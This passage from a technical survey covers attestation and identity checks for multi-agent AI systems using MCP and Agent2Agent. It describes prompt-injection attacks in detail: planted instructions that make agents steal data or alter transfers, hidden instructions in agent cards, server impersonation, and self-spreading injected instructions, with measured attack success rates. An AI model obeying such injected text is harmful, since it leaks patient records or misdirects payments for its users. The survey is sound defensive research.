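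Bodea and colleagues tested these policies with a modified version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. The five scenarios were data theft, repeated purchases, access to forbidden files, use of privileged tools and tampering with a task. Each combined 20 user requests with a malicious instruction planted in the agent's context. Without the policies, the attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With them, none succeeded over ten runs. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call.

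The researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies that block them, so the test shows only that a rule aimed at a known attack works. But an operator has to write the rules before knowing what the attacker will try. In the tampering scenario, the user asks the agent to transfer $125 and the planted instruction adds 1,000 to the amount. Omega asks the user to confirm the transfer, so the defense depends on the user noticing the wrong figure.

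Blocking an attack doesn't mean that the agent completes its task either. The team counted how often the model made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Planted instruction, no policy | Planted instruction, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1, 8B version | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policies helped because the model received an error message and could try again. But with the smallest model, an attacker could still stop most of the work without stealing anything.

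Omega also requires all the agents' owners to accept one orchestrator, and its fast channel works only within a VM. The hospital's O runs on a different cloud, so its connection to A still needs attested TLS.

### Shared memory between separate VMs

Two confidential VMs on the same server normally can't share protected memory, so they have to encrypt their messages and pass them through memory that the hypervisor can read. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction for Arm CCA, Arm's design for confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. CAEC changes the firmware that keeps realms apart so that two realms can agree to share memory that the hypervisor and all other realms can't access.

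If A and B ran in realms on one machine, they would connect as follows:

1. The firmware gives each realm a unique identifier and includes it in the realm's evidence.
2. A's owner attests B, and B's owner attests A. Each owner passes the other realm's identifier to its own realm.
3. A sets aside a region of its memory and authorizes B's identifier to read it, or to read and write it.
4. B reserves a region of the same size and names A as the source.
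5. The firmware finds both agreements and maps A's region into B's memory. A can withdraw access at any time.

The firmware has to issue the identifiers because the hypervisor could forge any identifier it controlled. Without CAEC, the firmware tells realms apart by their location in physical memory, so a malicious hypervisor could shut B down after the check and start a different realm in the same place.

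CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending messages through ordinary shared memory with OpenSSL encryption, and the gap grew with message size. It performed about as well as unencrypted shared memory, so the savings come from skipping encryption.

Realms can also share one copy of a language model. Sharing a small GPT-2 model between two realms cut their total memory use by 16.6%. Sharing a 3-billion-parameter Llama model among three realms cut it by 44.4%, from 7.8 GB to 4.3 GB. Running a model from shared memory took no longer than running it from private memory.

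Like Sakurai, Abdollahi and colleagues had no production Arm CCA hardware. They measured speed on a small Arm development board with 16 GB of memory, which emulated realms in software without the hardware checks that would isolate them. They acknowledge that real hardware may behave differently. They also confirmed that the design runs on Arm's official simulator.

The design can't run on SEV-SNP without hardware changes, because AMD's processors allow only one VM to own each protected page. Intel could perhaps add it to TDX by changing the firmware.

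Unlike Omega, CAEC has no orchestrator that the agents' owners must all trust, though they must all trust the firmware. CAEC doesn't check messages, so a hostile B can still write harmful text into the shared region. The number of attestations also grows with the number of connected pairs again, because the owners of any two realms that share memory must each attest the other's realm.

| | Contrast | Omega | CAEC |
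|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the agents | One confidential VM each | Privilege levels and address spaces in one VM | One realm each |
| Who admits an agent | Coordinator, using a manifest | Orchestrator, using a registry | Owners of the two realms |
| How agents exchange messages | TLS | Shared memory, after a policy check | Shared memory, without a policy check |
| Reach of the channel | Between machines | Within one VM | Within one machine |
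| State of the work | Released software | Prototype without privilege-level isolation | Prototype on emulated hardware |

### A second genuine copy

An honest verifier with an accurate list can still send secrets to the wrong place. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on SGX with an attacker who starts another copy of the victim's enclave. Suppose A is a Python program in an enclave. The measurement covers the Python interpreter but not the file system from which the interpreter then loads A's code and configuration.

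1. M starts the same interpreter in a genuine enclave and configures it to run M's own short script. The script returns hardware reports containing any report data that M requests.
2. An ordinary program outside the enclave contacts the verifier, pretends to be A and presents a TLS key that M generated.
3. The verifier asks for evidence. M's program gets a report from the enclave with M's key in the report data.
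4. The verifier sees genuine hardware, the right measurement and a matching key, and sends M the secrets.

M controls what the second copy puts in the report data, so it doesn't have to steal a key from A, as it would in the relay against nonce-and-key binders. The attack worked on SCONE, a system for running ordinary programs in SGX, and took 109 lines of code inside the enclave and 75 outside it. It also worked on SGX-LKL, a similar system whose enclaves accept only one configuration, because M configured its copy first.

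Gregor and colleagues' repair makes every enclave unique. The verifier generates a one-time token, and the system puts the token and the verifier's identity on a memory page that it adds to the enclave. The page changes the enclave's measurement, and the verifier can calculate the new value from the original enclave, the token and its own identity. It accepts each token only once. The enclave takes its configuration only from the verifier named on the page, so M can't configure a copy and then use it to collect A's secrets. On real applications, the repair increased running time by 1.03% to 13.2%.

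Confidential VMs that load code or settings after startup have a similar weakness. Contrast's initdata reduces it by fixing the images and environment variables. But Edgeless Systems' *Security considerations* acknowledges that the Coordinator treats all pods with the same policy as equal and can't limit how many certificates it issues for each policy. A hostile cluster operator could therefore start an eleventh pod from A's policy and get it admitted as A. As with M's rented copy of A, the harm would depend on what the policy allows.

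### What a compromised coordinator costs

When Contrast's Coordinator receives its first manifest, it generates a random secret seed. According to Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery*, the Coordinator uses this seed to derive the root key of its certification authority, a secret for each workload, and the key that signs the manifest history. Edgeless Systems advises users to consider the whole deployment compromised if the seed leaks.

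M could then issue itself a certificate in A's name, even with all of A's hardware protections still working. B would accept the certificate because B never asks for A's evidence. M could also sign a false manifest and decrypt any storage that the agents had encrypted with their workload secrets.

The setup tool gives the specialist firm a copy of the seed for recovery, encrypted with a key that the firm holds. Whoever has that key can also derive A's workload secret and read what A stored with it. If the hospital doesn't want the firm's staff to read its records, it has to avoid storage that relies on secrets derived from the seed.

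OSV's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes a flaw in Contrast versions before 1.4.1, with a severity of 7.1. A recovering Coordinator didn't check who had supplied its seed. An attacker could run a genuine Coordinator with an acceptable manifest and the attacker's own seed, then redirect traffic to it, and its evidence would pass verification. The attacker could then issue certificates and recover the secrets of workloads deployed afterward, but could not get the real Coordinator's seed or secrets.

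Users could detect the switch by comparing the root certificate with a copy from the first setup, but Contrast's tool didn't make this comparison by default when setting a new manifest. GitLab's *MarbleRun unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) lists a similar flaw from the same week in another Edgeless Systems product.

In Omega, an intruder in the orchestrator could read and change every message between the agents and approve any tool call. A fault in CAEC's firmware would expose all the realms on one machine. With pairwise attestation, an intruder who takes over one agent gets what that agent holds and what the others send it, but can't admit new agents on the others' behalf.

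The firm could use the Coordinator's certificates for routine calls and have A ask B for fresh evidence before sending it patient records. A stolen seed would then not be enough to impersonate B and obtain those records, as long as A gets B's expected measurement from somewhere other than the Coordinator.

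## Impersonation in the protocols that agents speak

Contrast, Omega and CAEC connect agents that already share a platform. O and A belong to different firms, so O must first find A's address, usually from A's agent card. If M can change the card, O may set up a validly attested connection to the wrong machine.

### Finding an agent and logging in

O can get A's card from the fixed path on A's web domain. A developer can also put the card or its address in O's configuration, which the A2A project's documentation suggests for private agents and testing. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) says the documentation also endorses a third option, a curated registry. Ghumare points out that no standard registry exists, so a company with many agents has to build or buy one.

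specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields. They are the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, input and output formats, and at least one interface with its URL, transport and protocol version. The provider's name, the login methods and any signatures are optional. None of these fields is meant for a measurement or for hardware evidence.

A2A has no authentication method of its own. *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*, by kt, describes the specification's authentication section as nearly empty. The section refers developers to OAuth 2.0 (which issues tokens that grant limited access), OpenID Connect (a sign-in layer on top of OAuth) or mutual TLS (in which both ends present certificates). Clients send their credentials in HTTP headers. According to cybersecurity-notes' *A2A*, the server should check them on every request.

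A therefore usually recognizes O by a token or key that works for anyone who holds it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry figure that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys. With a shared key, A can't tell O from any other program in the hospital group that has the key.

### A copied card with a different address

Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, has described an attack called shadowing, in which a card imitates a trusted one and changes only the endpoint URL. Against O, it could work like this:

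1. M copies A's public card, replaces the URL with a hostname that M owns, and gets the card into a registry that O uses.
2. O picks the card because the skills match, and opens a TLS connection to M's hostname.
3. M presents a valid web certificate for that hostname.
4. If O asks for evidence, M starts A's published image on a rented confidential VM, which answers with true evidence for this connection.
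5. O finds that the certificate matches the hostname and the evidence matches A's measurement, so it sends the patient records.

Checking the certificate and the evidence together stopped the earlier diversion attack because O already knew A's hostname. That check doesn't help here because O learned the hostname from M. Session binding doesn't help either, because the evidence belongs to the connection. If O doesn't ask for evidence, M needs no confidential VM and can read the records on an ordinary server.

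Palo Alto Networks also described context poisoning. A client often gives the card's descriptions and example prompts to its language model, so M can hide instructions in them. M could, for example, tell O's model to prefer M's agent for every billing task.

### What a signature on the card proves

Version 0.3 of the protocol added a signature field, and version 1.0 specified how to use it. The specialist firm puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed key order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. It signs those bytes and attaches a header that names the signing key and can include a web address for the public key. O rebuilds the canonical form, gets the public key and checks the signature. If M has changed the URL, the check fails.

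M can try to avoid this check by deleting the signature. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, describes signing and verifying as separate features that developers have to turn on. O must therefore reject any unsigned card in the name of a firm that signs its cards.

M can also sign the altered card with its own key and point the header to its own key address. O will accept the card if it trusts whichever key the card names. Ghumare notes that, after verifying a signature, a client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. O needs to get the firm's key, or at least its domain, from a source other than the card.

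With the right key, O can verify that the firm published this description of A and that nobody has altered it. Like a web certificate, the signature doesn't show what software is running at the URL. Otsuka and colleagues rate the protocol's contribution to identity as integrity only. They add that anyone can copy an agent's weights and run many instances, so only binding an instance to hardware can establish that it is unique.

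The listed fields also don't include an expiry date. M could reuse an old signed card that gives a hostname the firm has since abandoned, register that hostname and wait for O to connect. An IETF draft for cards with selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal only some fields, includes key binding. This requires the party presenting the card to prove that it holds a particular private key, which M could not do with only a copied card.

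### Results that arrive over another connection

For Agent2Agent tasks that run for hours, O can give A a web address and a token, and A sends updates to that address. These updates come over a new TLS connection, on which A is the client. O's earlier check of A's evidence doesn't cover this connection, and O may recognize the sender only by the token.

Anyone who steals the token could therefore send O false billing results. Ghumare recommends a different token for each registration, so that a stolen token affects only one task. O could also require evidence on the incoming connection, but the formal study of relay attacks modeled evidence only from the server.

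An impersonator can also ask for more access. Version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task until somebody supplies a credential or an approval. Ghumare advises sending credentials over a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, so that other agents on the path can't read them, but this doesn't help if M is the requesting agent.

### How a tool server presents itself

In the July 2026 version of MCP, every server must answer a request called server/discover, though clients don't have to send it. The reply contains the supported protocol versions, the server's capabilities and optional instructions for the language model. The server should also give its name and version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), servers report this identity themselves and the protocol doesn't verify it. The identity is meant for display, logging and debugging, and clients should not use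 it for security decisions.

M's server can therefore present itself under T's name and version number, and its instructions may go straight into A's context. Tool descriptions have the same weakness. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers call these labels hints, which clients must not trust unless they already trust the server. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a 2025 review of MCP security, lists redirected tool calls among the consequences of server impersonation.

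MCP's authorization rules mainly govern whether a client may use a server. CapiscIO's *MCP Server Identity Disclosure and Verification* (2026), a vendor draft from January, lets clients check servers too, by giving each server an identity that can be verified cryptographically whatever its network address. An IETF draft proposes a discovery file for MCP servers, with an optional signature and keys published through DNS. In this file, the server also declares its own "trust class". M could forge DNS answers on a network it controls unless the domain signs its records. Neither a verified name nor a declared trust class shows what software T runs.

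Since MCP is now stateless, A can't check T's evidence once and attach the result to an MCP session. It has to tie the evidence to each TLS connection or to individual messages.

### Three weaknesses and 847 attack scenarios

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) analyzed MCP's specification as of December 2024 and identified three weaknesses. They consider these part of the protocol, so fixing bugs in individual servers would not remove them.

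Servers declare their own capabilities, and clients can't check these claims against an authoritative source. A server that at first offers only documents can later ask to use the client's language model.

Another involves sampling, in which a server asks the client's model to generate text. The server writes the prompt and may label it as a message from the user, in which case the model receives it in the same form as the user's own words. Maloyan and Namiot tested Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none showed the user that such a message came from a server.

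The third weakness is the lack of separation between servers. An agent puts all their replies into one context, without recording which server sent which text. If A also uses a scheduling tool that M runs, M could reply with instructions to fetch patient records from T and include them in A's next scheduling request.

To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing sets of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 for MCP's own features. They used five servers, one deliberately malicious, and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they connected the same tools through direct function calls, with the same malicious text and matching network delays.

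| Attack | Success with direct function calls | Success with MCP | Success with MCP and AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool replies | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarize the result as a 23–41% increase in attack success. These figures are percentage points and cover only two rows, manipulated tool replies and attacks across servers. The success rate of hidden instructions rose by 16.6 points. In a separate comparison with the benchmarks' published results, they put the increase at 7 to 15 points, so the size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline.

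With one hostile server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server connected and 78.3% of the time when five were connected. The models date from 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents. The lack of separation between servers doesn't depend on the model, although a better model may resist more of the attacks.

### What AttestMCP changes

AttestMCP is Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension to MCP. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with hardware attestation. Forough and colleagues list it as TEE-backed in a comparison table, but the design contains no TEE. It makes these changes:

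- A certificate authority signs a list of the capabilities that each server may use. Publishers prove that they control a web domain or an account at a package registry.
- Each message carries a timestamp, a nonce and a keyed checksum, and the client rejects repeated nonces and messages older than 30 seconds.
- Sampling requests carry a tag that identifies the server behind them.
- The client asks the user before data passes from one server to another.

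The researchers implemented it as a client add-on and repeated the tests. Overall attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The add-on delayed messages by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had cached the certificate.

AttestMCP's reported protection against attacks across servers may greatly reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. In a separate test, asking the user before each transfer reduced the success rate of these attacks from 61.3% to 31.7%, and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% with no restriction. Banning transfers reduced the attack success rate to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of tasks. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet the reported success rate of these attacks against it is also 8.7%. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why the two rates match. If AttestMCP's result came from a complete ban, agents would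 have failed about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

The tests also assume that users read every request carefully, though the researchers acknowledge that people who see many such requests may approve them out of habit. The researchers did not try to bypass AttestMCP itself.

It is unclear whether M could reuse T's capability certificate. The paper's example contains no public key, and Maloyan and Namiot don't describe how the client and server agree on the key for the checksum. Without that key, M can't produce valid messages. M could also get a genuine certificate for its own server and return harmful text from it, an attack that Maloyan and Namiot say AttestMCP doesn't address.

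MCP has since changed to reduce the sampling problem. The July version deprecated sampling, although it will keep working for at least twelve months. That version also allows a server to send requests to the client only while it is processing a request from that client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). M's server can therefore prompt A only during a call that A makes. The release announcement mentions neither capability certificates nor origin tags.

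### Hardware evidence in the card

Forough and colleagues found that neither protocol's specification includes attestation, and that clients have no standard way to verify that a tool server runs in a TEE. Designers could add attestation evidence to the agent card, to a token or to each message.

The Agent2Agent card can already carry attestation evidence. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that an agent can declare extensions in its card, each with an identifier, its own parameters and a flag that makes support mandatory for clients. The agent could put its evidence in those parameters.

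But M can copy the card along with the evidence, which can't contain O's nonce. Copying fails only if the evidence covers a public key and O makes the other end prove that it has the matching private key, as in RA-TLS.

The card could be more useful for publishing expected measurements. If the firm signs a card that lists A's current measurement, O can compare that measurement with fresh evidence from the connection. Copying the card wouldn't help M, because it contains no evidence. The firm would have to publish a new card with each software update and be able to withdraw the old one, or M could keep running an old, flawed version.

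### Hardware evidence in a token

*The Authorization Type Attestation (ATA) Protocol* (Anokhin, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF in June, puts the evidence in a token beneath the agent protocols. ATA is meant to show whether a person or an AI provider authorized a session. As in the passport model, an AI provider's machine gets the token from a verifier, in the standard Entity Attestation Token format. It presents the token in an extension to the TLS handshake, or just after the handshake if network equipment blocks the extension. MCP and Agent2Agent messages follow unchanged. A may announce support for ATA in its card, but O relies on the token.

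The draft leaves open whether M could copy the token. The AI provider's end generates a session key and signs it with its hardware credential, but Anokhin leaves the message format, TLS integration, key derivation and the token's exact contents to the next version. If the token doesn't depend on a secret from the current connection, M can relay it like other evidence.

M could also obtain a valid token for its own confidential VM, with a certificate for its own company. Anokhin warns that an attacker might register a company with a similar name, and recommends that recipients keep a list of approved providers. The draft excludes model weights and versions, so recipients couldn't tell from the token that the firm had replaced A's model.

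ATA treats sessions without a token as ordinary traffic so that existing software keeps working. M could block the token, and O might continue without it. To prevent this, O would have to refuse unattested sessions whenever it sends patient records.

The proposal is at a very early stage. The draft is at version 00 and expires on December 20, 2026, and Anokhin plans to request registration of new web address types once a working group and a reference implementation exist.

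### Hardware evidence for each message

In Omega, messages between agents include the sender's attested identity, which is a hash-based commitment to its full software configuration. Agents on separate machines could do something similar with signatures. An agent would send evidence covering its signing key once, then sign each message with that key. The orchestrator could then check many messages without a new hardware report for each one.

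M can copy A's evidence and old messages, but it can't sign new messages without A's key. A's signature has to cover the intended recipient, the task identifier and the request that the message answers. Otherwise M could take A's approval of one insurance claim and present it as approval of another.

M can still sit between O and A and relay signed messages unchanged. The signatures would reveal any alteration, but they don't hide the contents. To keep the patient records from M, O must encrypt them to a key that A's evidence covers, or send them over a session-bound connection.

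Message signatures suit the new MCP because they don't depend on a session, and O can still verify them after a gateway has decrypted the TLS traffic. But if M steals the signing key, it can forge A's messages until the firm replaces the key.

Existing systems have only parts of a protocol that ties each message to an attested sender. Omega's messages stay within one confidential VM, while AttestMCP authenticates messages between separate programs without hardware evidence. Forough and colleagues regard a protocol that combines the two as an open design problem.

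## Chains of several agents

Every check so far has involved two machines, but a delegated task often passes through more. Suppose a clerk in the hospital's billing office sends O a request. O delegates it to A, A delegates part of it to B, and B calls the tool server T to fetch the patient's prescriptions. Even if all four connections carry evidence in both directions, the clerk's program receives evidence only from O. That evidence describes O's software and contains nothing about A, B or T.

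### When one check supports the next

O has checked A, and A has checked B. Whether the clerk can rely on B depends on what O's and A's code does. Somebody the hospital trusts has to read O's code and confirm that it sends records only to peers that pass a particular check. O's evidence shows that this code is running, so the clerk can conclude that whichever machine received the records passed the check. The same reasoning about A's code covers B. More generally, according to Forough and colleagues, whether trust carries over depends on what the claims in the evidence mean, how the system delegates work, and whether anyone has authorized the machine in the middle to attest others.

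The argument needs four things at every hop:

1. The measured code enforces a stated policy on which peers may receive the data.
2. The code ties the peer's evidence to the connection that carries the data.
3. The evidence is recent enough for the decision.
4. The machine that does the check is entitled to make that judgment for the user.

Suppose the first is missing because A reads its list of approved peers from a file that the cloud operator can edit after launch. M adds its own program to the list. A then checks M's evidence correctly, finds the program on the list and sends M the records. A's evidence does not change. The outcome is just as bad if A's language model picks the peer and no fixed code checks its choice, because a sentence in a patient file could redirect the records.

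Even under a fixed policy, the clerk has to trust more than the machines that handled the request. If O accepts three versions of A, and each of those accepts four versions of B, the clerk may be relying on up to twelve versions of B. A policy that accepts anything the specialist firm signs covers every program the firm signs, including future ones.

Policies that list exact measurements are narrower but harder to maintain. If B's image contains T's measurement, a new version of T requires a new image for B. That changes B's measurement, so A needs a new image, and then O does too. Two agents that check each other can't each contain the other's measurement, because each measurement would depend on the other. Designers can avoid both problems by building a public key into each image and letting the key's owner sign the current list of measurements. The clerk then has to trust the key's owner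 as well as the code.

*Arca* (2026), a design for protected containers, lets an enclave record its choice of peer in hardware evidence. The enclave that talks to the user puts its own image hash in its report data, along with a second enclave's public key and image hash. The user can then assess the second enclave without connecting to it. The signature shows that the first enclave's software chose that key and image, but not that it checked anything first, so the user still has to know what that software does.

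If A ties B's evidence only to a nonce, M can relay the evidence and take the records from A, just as it can over a single connection. The clerk cannot detect this, because the evidence on the other three hops remains valid. The records are therefore only as secure as the weakest hop in the chain.

Old evidence is a greater problem in a chain because the delays add up. Suppose A checks B once a day and gives O a signed summary. O accepts summaries up to a day old and passes the finding on to the clerk, whose program also accepts statements up to a day old. The clerk could be relying on what A found three days ago. If the three parties allow delays of *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃*, the evidence about the last machine can be as old as *d₁* + *d₂* + *d₃*. If the clerk sends O a new nonce, that renews only O's statement.

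Entitlement is easy to overlook because nothing technical fails without it. A applies the specialist firm's rules, which may accept B on any genuine machine, while the hospital's contract requires machines in the hospital's country. Even if A's evidence is valid and A enforces its policy faithfully, the clerk can't conclude that B meets the hospital's rule. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a reference model for evidence that one organization gives another, requires the recipient to check who issued each statement of authority, through which chain of delegation, for which audience and scope, and for how long. If the authority is missing, stale, revoked or out of scope, the recipient refuses the request or treats it as uncertain.

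### What can go wrong between attested agents

An agent in the middle of a chain handles other machines' evidence, credentials and results, and can misuse each of them.

**Another agent's evidence.** Suppose the specialist firm saves money by running A on an ordinary server, while B runs in a confidential VM from an image that O also accepts. When O sends A a nonce, A forwards it to B and returns B's evidence as its own. Session binding stops this, because the binder in B's evidence comes from the connection between A and B, and O expects a binder from its own connection with A.

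The defense depends on B's software producing evidence only for B's own connections. If B put any value a peer sent it into its report data, A could ask B to sign the binder for O's connection. Designers of chains therefore have to check how every agent fills that field, including agents that never receive sensitive data.

Session binding doesn't stop a subtler version, in which A openly identifies itself but gives B's evidence to O as proof that B worked out the billing codes. The evidence is genuine, and A may have connected to B, but A could have discarded B's answer and invented another. O isn't a party to the connection between A and B, so a binder for that connection can't prove to O that the answer came from B. O needs B to sign both the result and O's request with a key covered by B's evidence.

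O gives A a token for looking up one patient's record, and A passes it to B so that B can query T. If T accepts the token from whoever holds it, an intruder in B can do anything the token permits. Session binding doesn't help, because it can identify the machine calling T but not the agent O meant to authorize.

Otsuka and colleagues state the rule that each delegation in a chain may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. They found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a recipient verify a chain of several. Agent2Agent doesn't fill this gap. When an agent pauses a task to ask for authorization, the request travels up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it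 lasts and how to revoke it.

An attested connection does not stop an agent from reusing an old result or delegation. TLS rejects replayed traffic within a connection, and a session-bound protocol rejects evidence from earlier sessions, but neither examines what a message contains. A can send O a result that B signed last week, before the patient's prescription changed, over a new and properly attested connection. B can likewise reuse a delegation from a finished task. To prevent this, the signer has to include a request identifier and an expiry time, and the recipient has to remember which identifiers it has already accepted.

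**Injected instructions.** T returns a patient's file in which someone has typed an instruction to add a false billing code and repeat the instruction in the answer. B's model follows it, and its answer carries the instruction to A and then to O. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-replicating form of this attack, called Prompt Infection, that spreads between agents like a computer virus. Nobody has changed any software or traffic, so every measurement matches and every binder is correct. Attestation could make matters worse if O's developers let its model give more weight to text from attested peers.

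Designers can limit what a misled agent can do. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) treats the language model and everything it starts as untrusted. A separate program holds the agent's signing keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The model can request an action, but the software that runs the agent reads the service's name from the live TLS connection. Instructions in T's file could therefore make B's model request a harmful action at T, but they couldn't trick B into producing a login for T that works on M's server. Passkeys protect people from fake websites in the same way, except that the browser reads the site's name.

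### Five ways to check a whole chain

The remedies differ mostly in who must be trusted and who learns about whom.

| Remedy | Whom the clerk must trust | Cost | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway that checks every machine | The gateway, its operator and its list of approved software | One check per machine | The gateway learns who takes part, and can read the data if it decrypts the traffic |
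| Hop-by-hop checks, with policies in measured code | The authors of the code and policies at every hop | One check per connection, and new policies when software changes | Each machine learns only about its neighbors |
| All evidence forwarded to the user | The chip makers, and the code that links one hop to the next | The user checks every machine and needs every expected measurement | The user learns the suppliers, versions and patch levels along the chain |
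| Delegation tokens tied to attested keys | The first issuer and the software that holds each key | A few signature checks per request | Later recipients see the earlier delegations |
| Signed records in a log | The software that writes the records, and whoever keeps the log | Storage and later review | Readers of the log learn who worked with whom |

A gateway is easiest for the clerk, who needs to judge only one machine, but it concentrates the risk in the same way as Contrast's Coordinator.

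Hop-by-hop checks need no central party, and with a design such as TLSLatch, each check delays only the start of a connection. The larger burden falls on the people who must read the code at every hop and update the policies as the software changes.

Forwarding all the evidence removes only part of the need to trust intermediaries. The clerk's program could send one nonce down the chain and get back four pieces of evidence. These would prove that four genuine machines had answered, but not that the records traveled between those machines. Only the two ends of a connection can recompute a binder made from its secrets, so the clerk has to rely on A's code to have checked the binder for the connection between A and B. The specialist firm may also object to showing every customer which suppliers it uses and how well patched they are.

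When an intermediary doesn't need to read the data, encryption gives a stronger result. If A only passes prescriptions on to B, O can encrypt them to a key that B's evidence covers. A can then delay or drop the message but can't read it.

### Delegation tokens and stolen keys

A delegation token can carry the chain of permission along with the request. Tied to attested keys, it would work like this:

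1. O signs a token that names the action, the patient, an expiry time and A's public key, which A's evidence covers.
2. A adds a block that narrows the permission to prescriptions and names B's attested key.
3. B sends the token to T and signs its request with B's private key.
4. T checks every signature, confirms that each block only narrows the one before, and checks that the request's signature matches the last key named.

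Someone who steals the token but not B's key fails at step 4. An intruder inside B can still use the token, but only for this patient's prescriptions and only until it expires.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds tokens with this append-only structure for MCP and Agent2Agent. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain five deep takes under a millisecond. In a multi-agent deployment using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The system rejected all 600 attack attempts in Prakash's tests. Only the chained tokens caught attempts to exceed the permitted delegation depth or evade the audit.

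*SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain of tokens more formally. Each token holds a sender, a recipient, the permitted actions, a statement of intent, policy constraints, an expiry time, a signature and the hash of the previous token. A valid chain starts with a human user, and each token's recipient is the sender of the next. The tokens have no field for a hardware measurement, so a recipient can trace who may act but cannot learn from the chain what software holds the keys.

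Hash links don't prevent forged delegations when a signing key leaks. Suppose M steals B's key. M can write a record in B's name, include the hash of a record of O's that M has seen, and sign it. The link and the signature are both valid, so O falsely appears to have delegated work to B.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three designs against this attack. In the first, a simple linked list, the child signs a hash of the parent's record. The second replaces that hash with a Merkle root, a single hash that covers the whole path so far. In the third, both firms sign each delegation between them, and their signatures cover the parent's record and every field of the child's. An attacker with only the child's key can always forge a link in the first two designs, but in the third would also have to forge the parent's signature. An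 attacker with both keys defeats all three.

The same system signs results. The software that runs each agent, not the agent, hashes every output and signs the hash together with a random number, an expiry time and the agent's depth in the chain. The depth lets a recipient notice if someone has cut the path short. Liu and Yu altered 27,000 paths so that they should fail the check, and their checker accepted none. They treat this as a test of their code, since the security argument rests on the signatures.

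They also ran a live chain in which one agent found another through its agent card and called it over Agent2Agent. The second agent queried an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a small Llama model.

| Design | Mean time per task | Evidence per task | Record made with the child's key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
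| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

In a test with 30 tasks per design, the simpler linked list was slower than the co-signed version, so the differences in time are probably mostly noise. In a separate test on three Amazon servers, creating a co-signed record took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, excluding time spent on TLS and the model.

With co-signing, delegation fails if the parent is offline when the child starts. The design also assumes that each firm's runtime signs exactly what the agent released, and that someone controls which firms may register keys. Liu and Yu's checker detects a replayed record only if it has already received that record itself, so a different recipient might still accept the replay.

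Attestation could support the assumption about the runtime if A's evidence covered the runtime's signing key, but Liu and Yu's prototype doesn't include this step.

### Signed records in a shared log

Zou, Liu and colleagues designed BlockA2A for agents whose owners share no central authority. The first of its three layers gives each agent a decentralized identifier, a name backed by a key that the agent's owner controls without a central registrar. The second stores commitments to each task's participants, inputs, outputs and changes of state on a blockchain, so no single firm can rewrite the history. The third uses smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, to decide what each agent may do and to withdraw a compromised agent's permissions. A further component flags misbehaving agents and halts their work.

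The researchers report that most of the critical security operations finished in under a second. That is acceptable for a task that lasts minutes, but slow compared with the few milliseconds that co-signed records take. Hardware evidence is not one of the three layers. Forough and colleagues describe BlockA2A as a complement to attestation, in which TEEs establish which code is running and the ledger records what was done. Someone would still have to join the two, for example by having each agent sign its ledger entries with an attested key. A shared ledger also exposes who works with whom. Even if it holds only hashes of the patient data, its readers may learn that the hospital's orchestrator called a particular billing firm and how often.

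The group has since abandoned the blockchain. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *InterSAGE* that transaction delays, fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger limited where BlockA2A could run. InterSAGE instead keeps a chain of signed records for each agent and relies on the operating system's kernel to protect the signing key. An identity card binds an agent to its developer, code package, operator and deployment, with a separate signature for each, so an attacker who takes over the operator's systems can't pass off different code as the developer's.

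With this choice, A has to protect the kernel that guards the key. A's cloud operator controls the host, so that kernel would have to be inside A's confidential VM, where the measurement covers it. InterSAGE is a position paper and leaves its proofs and speed tests to future work.

### Google's Private AI Compute

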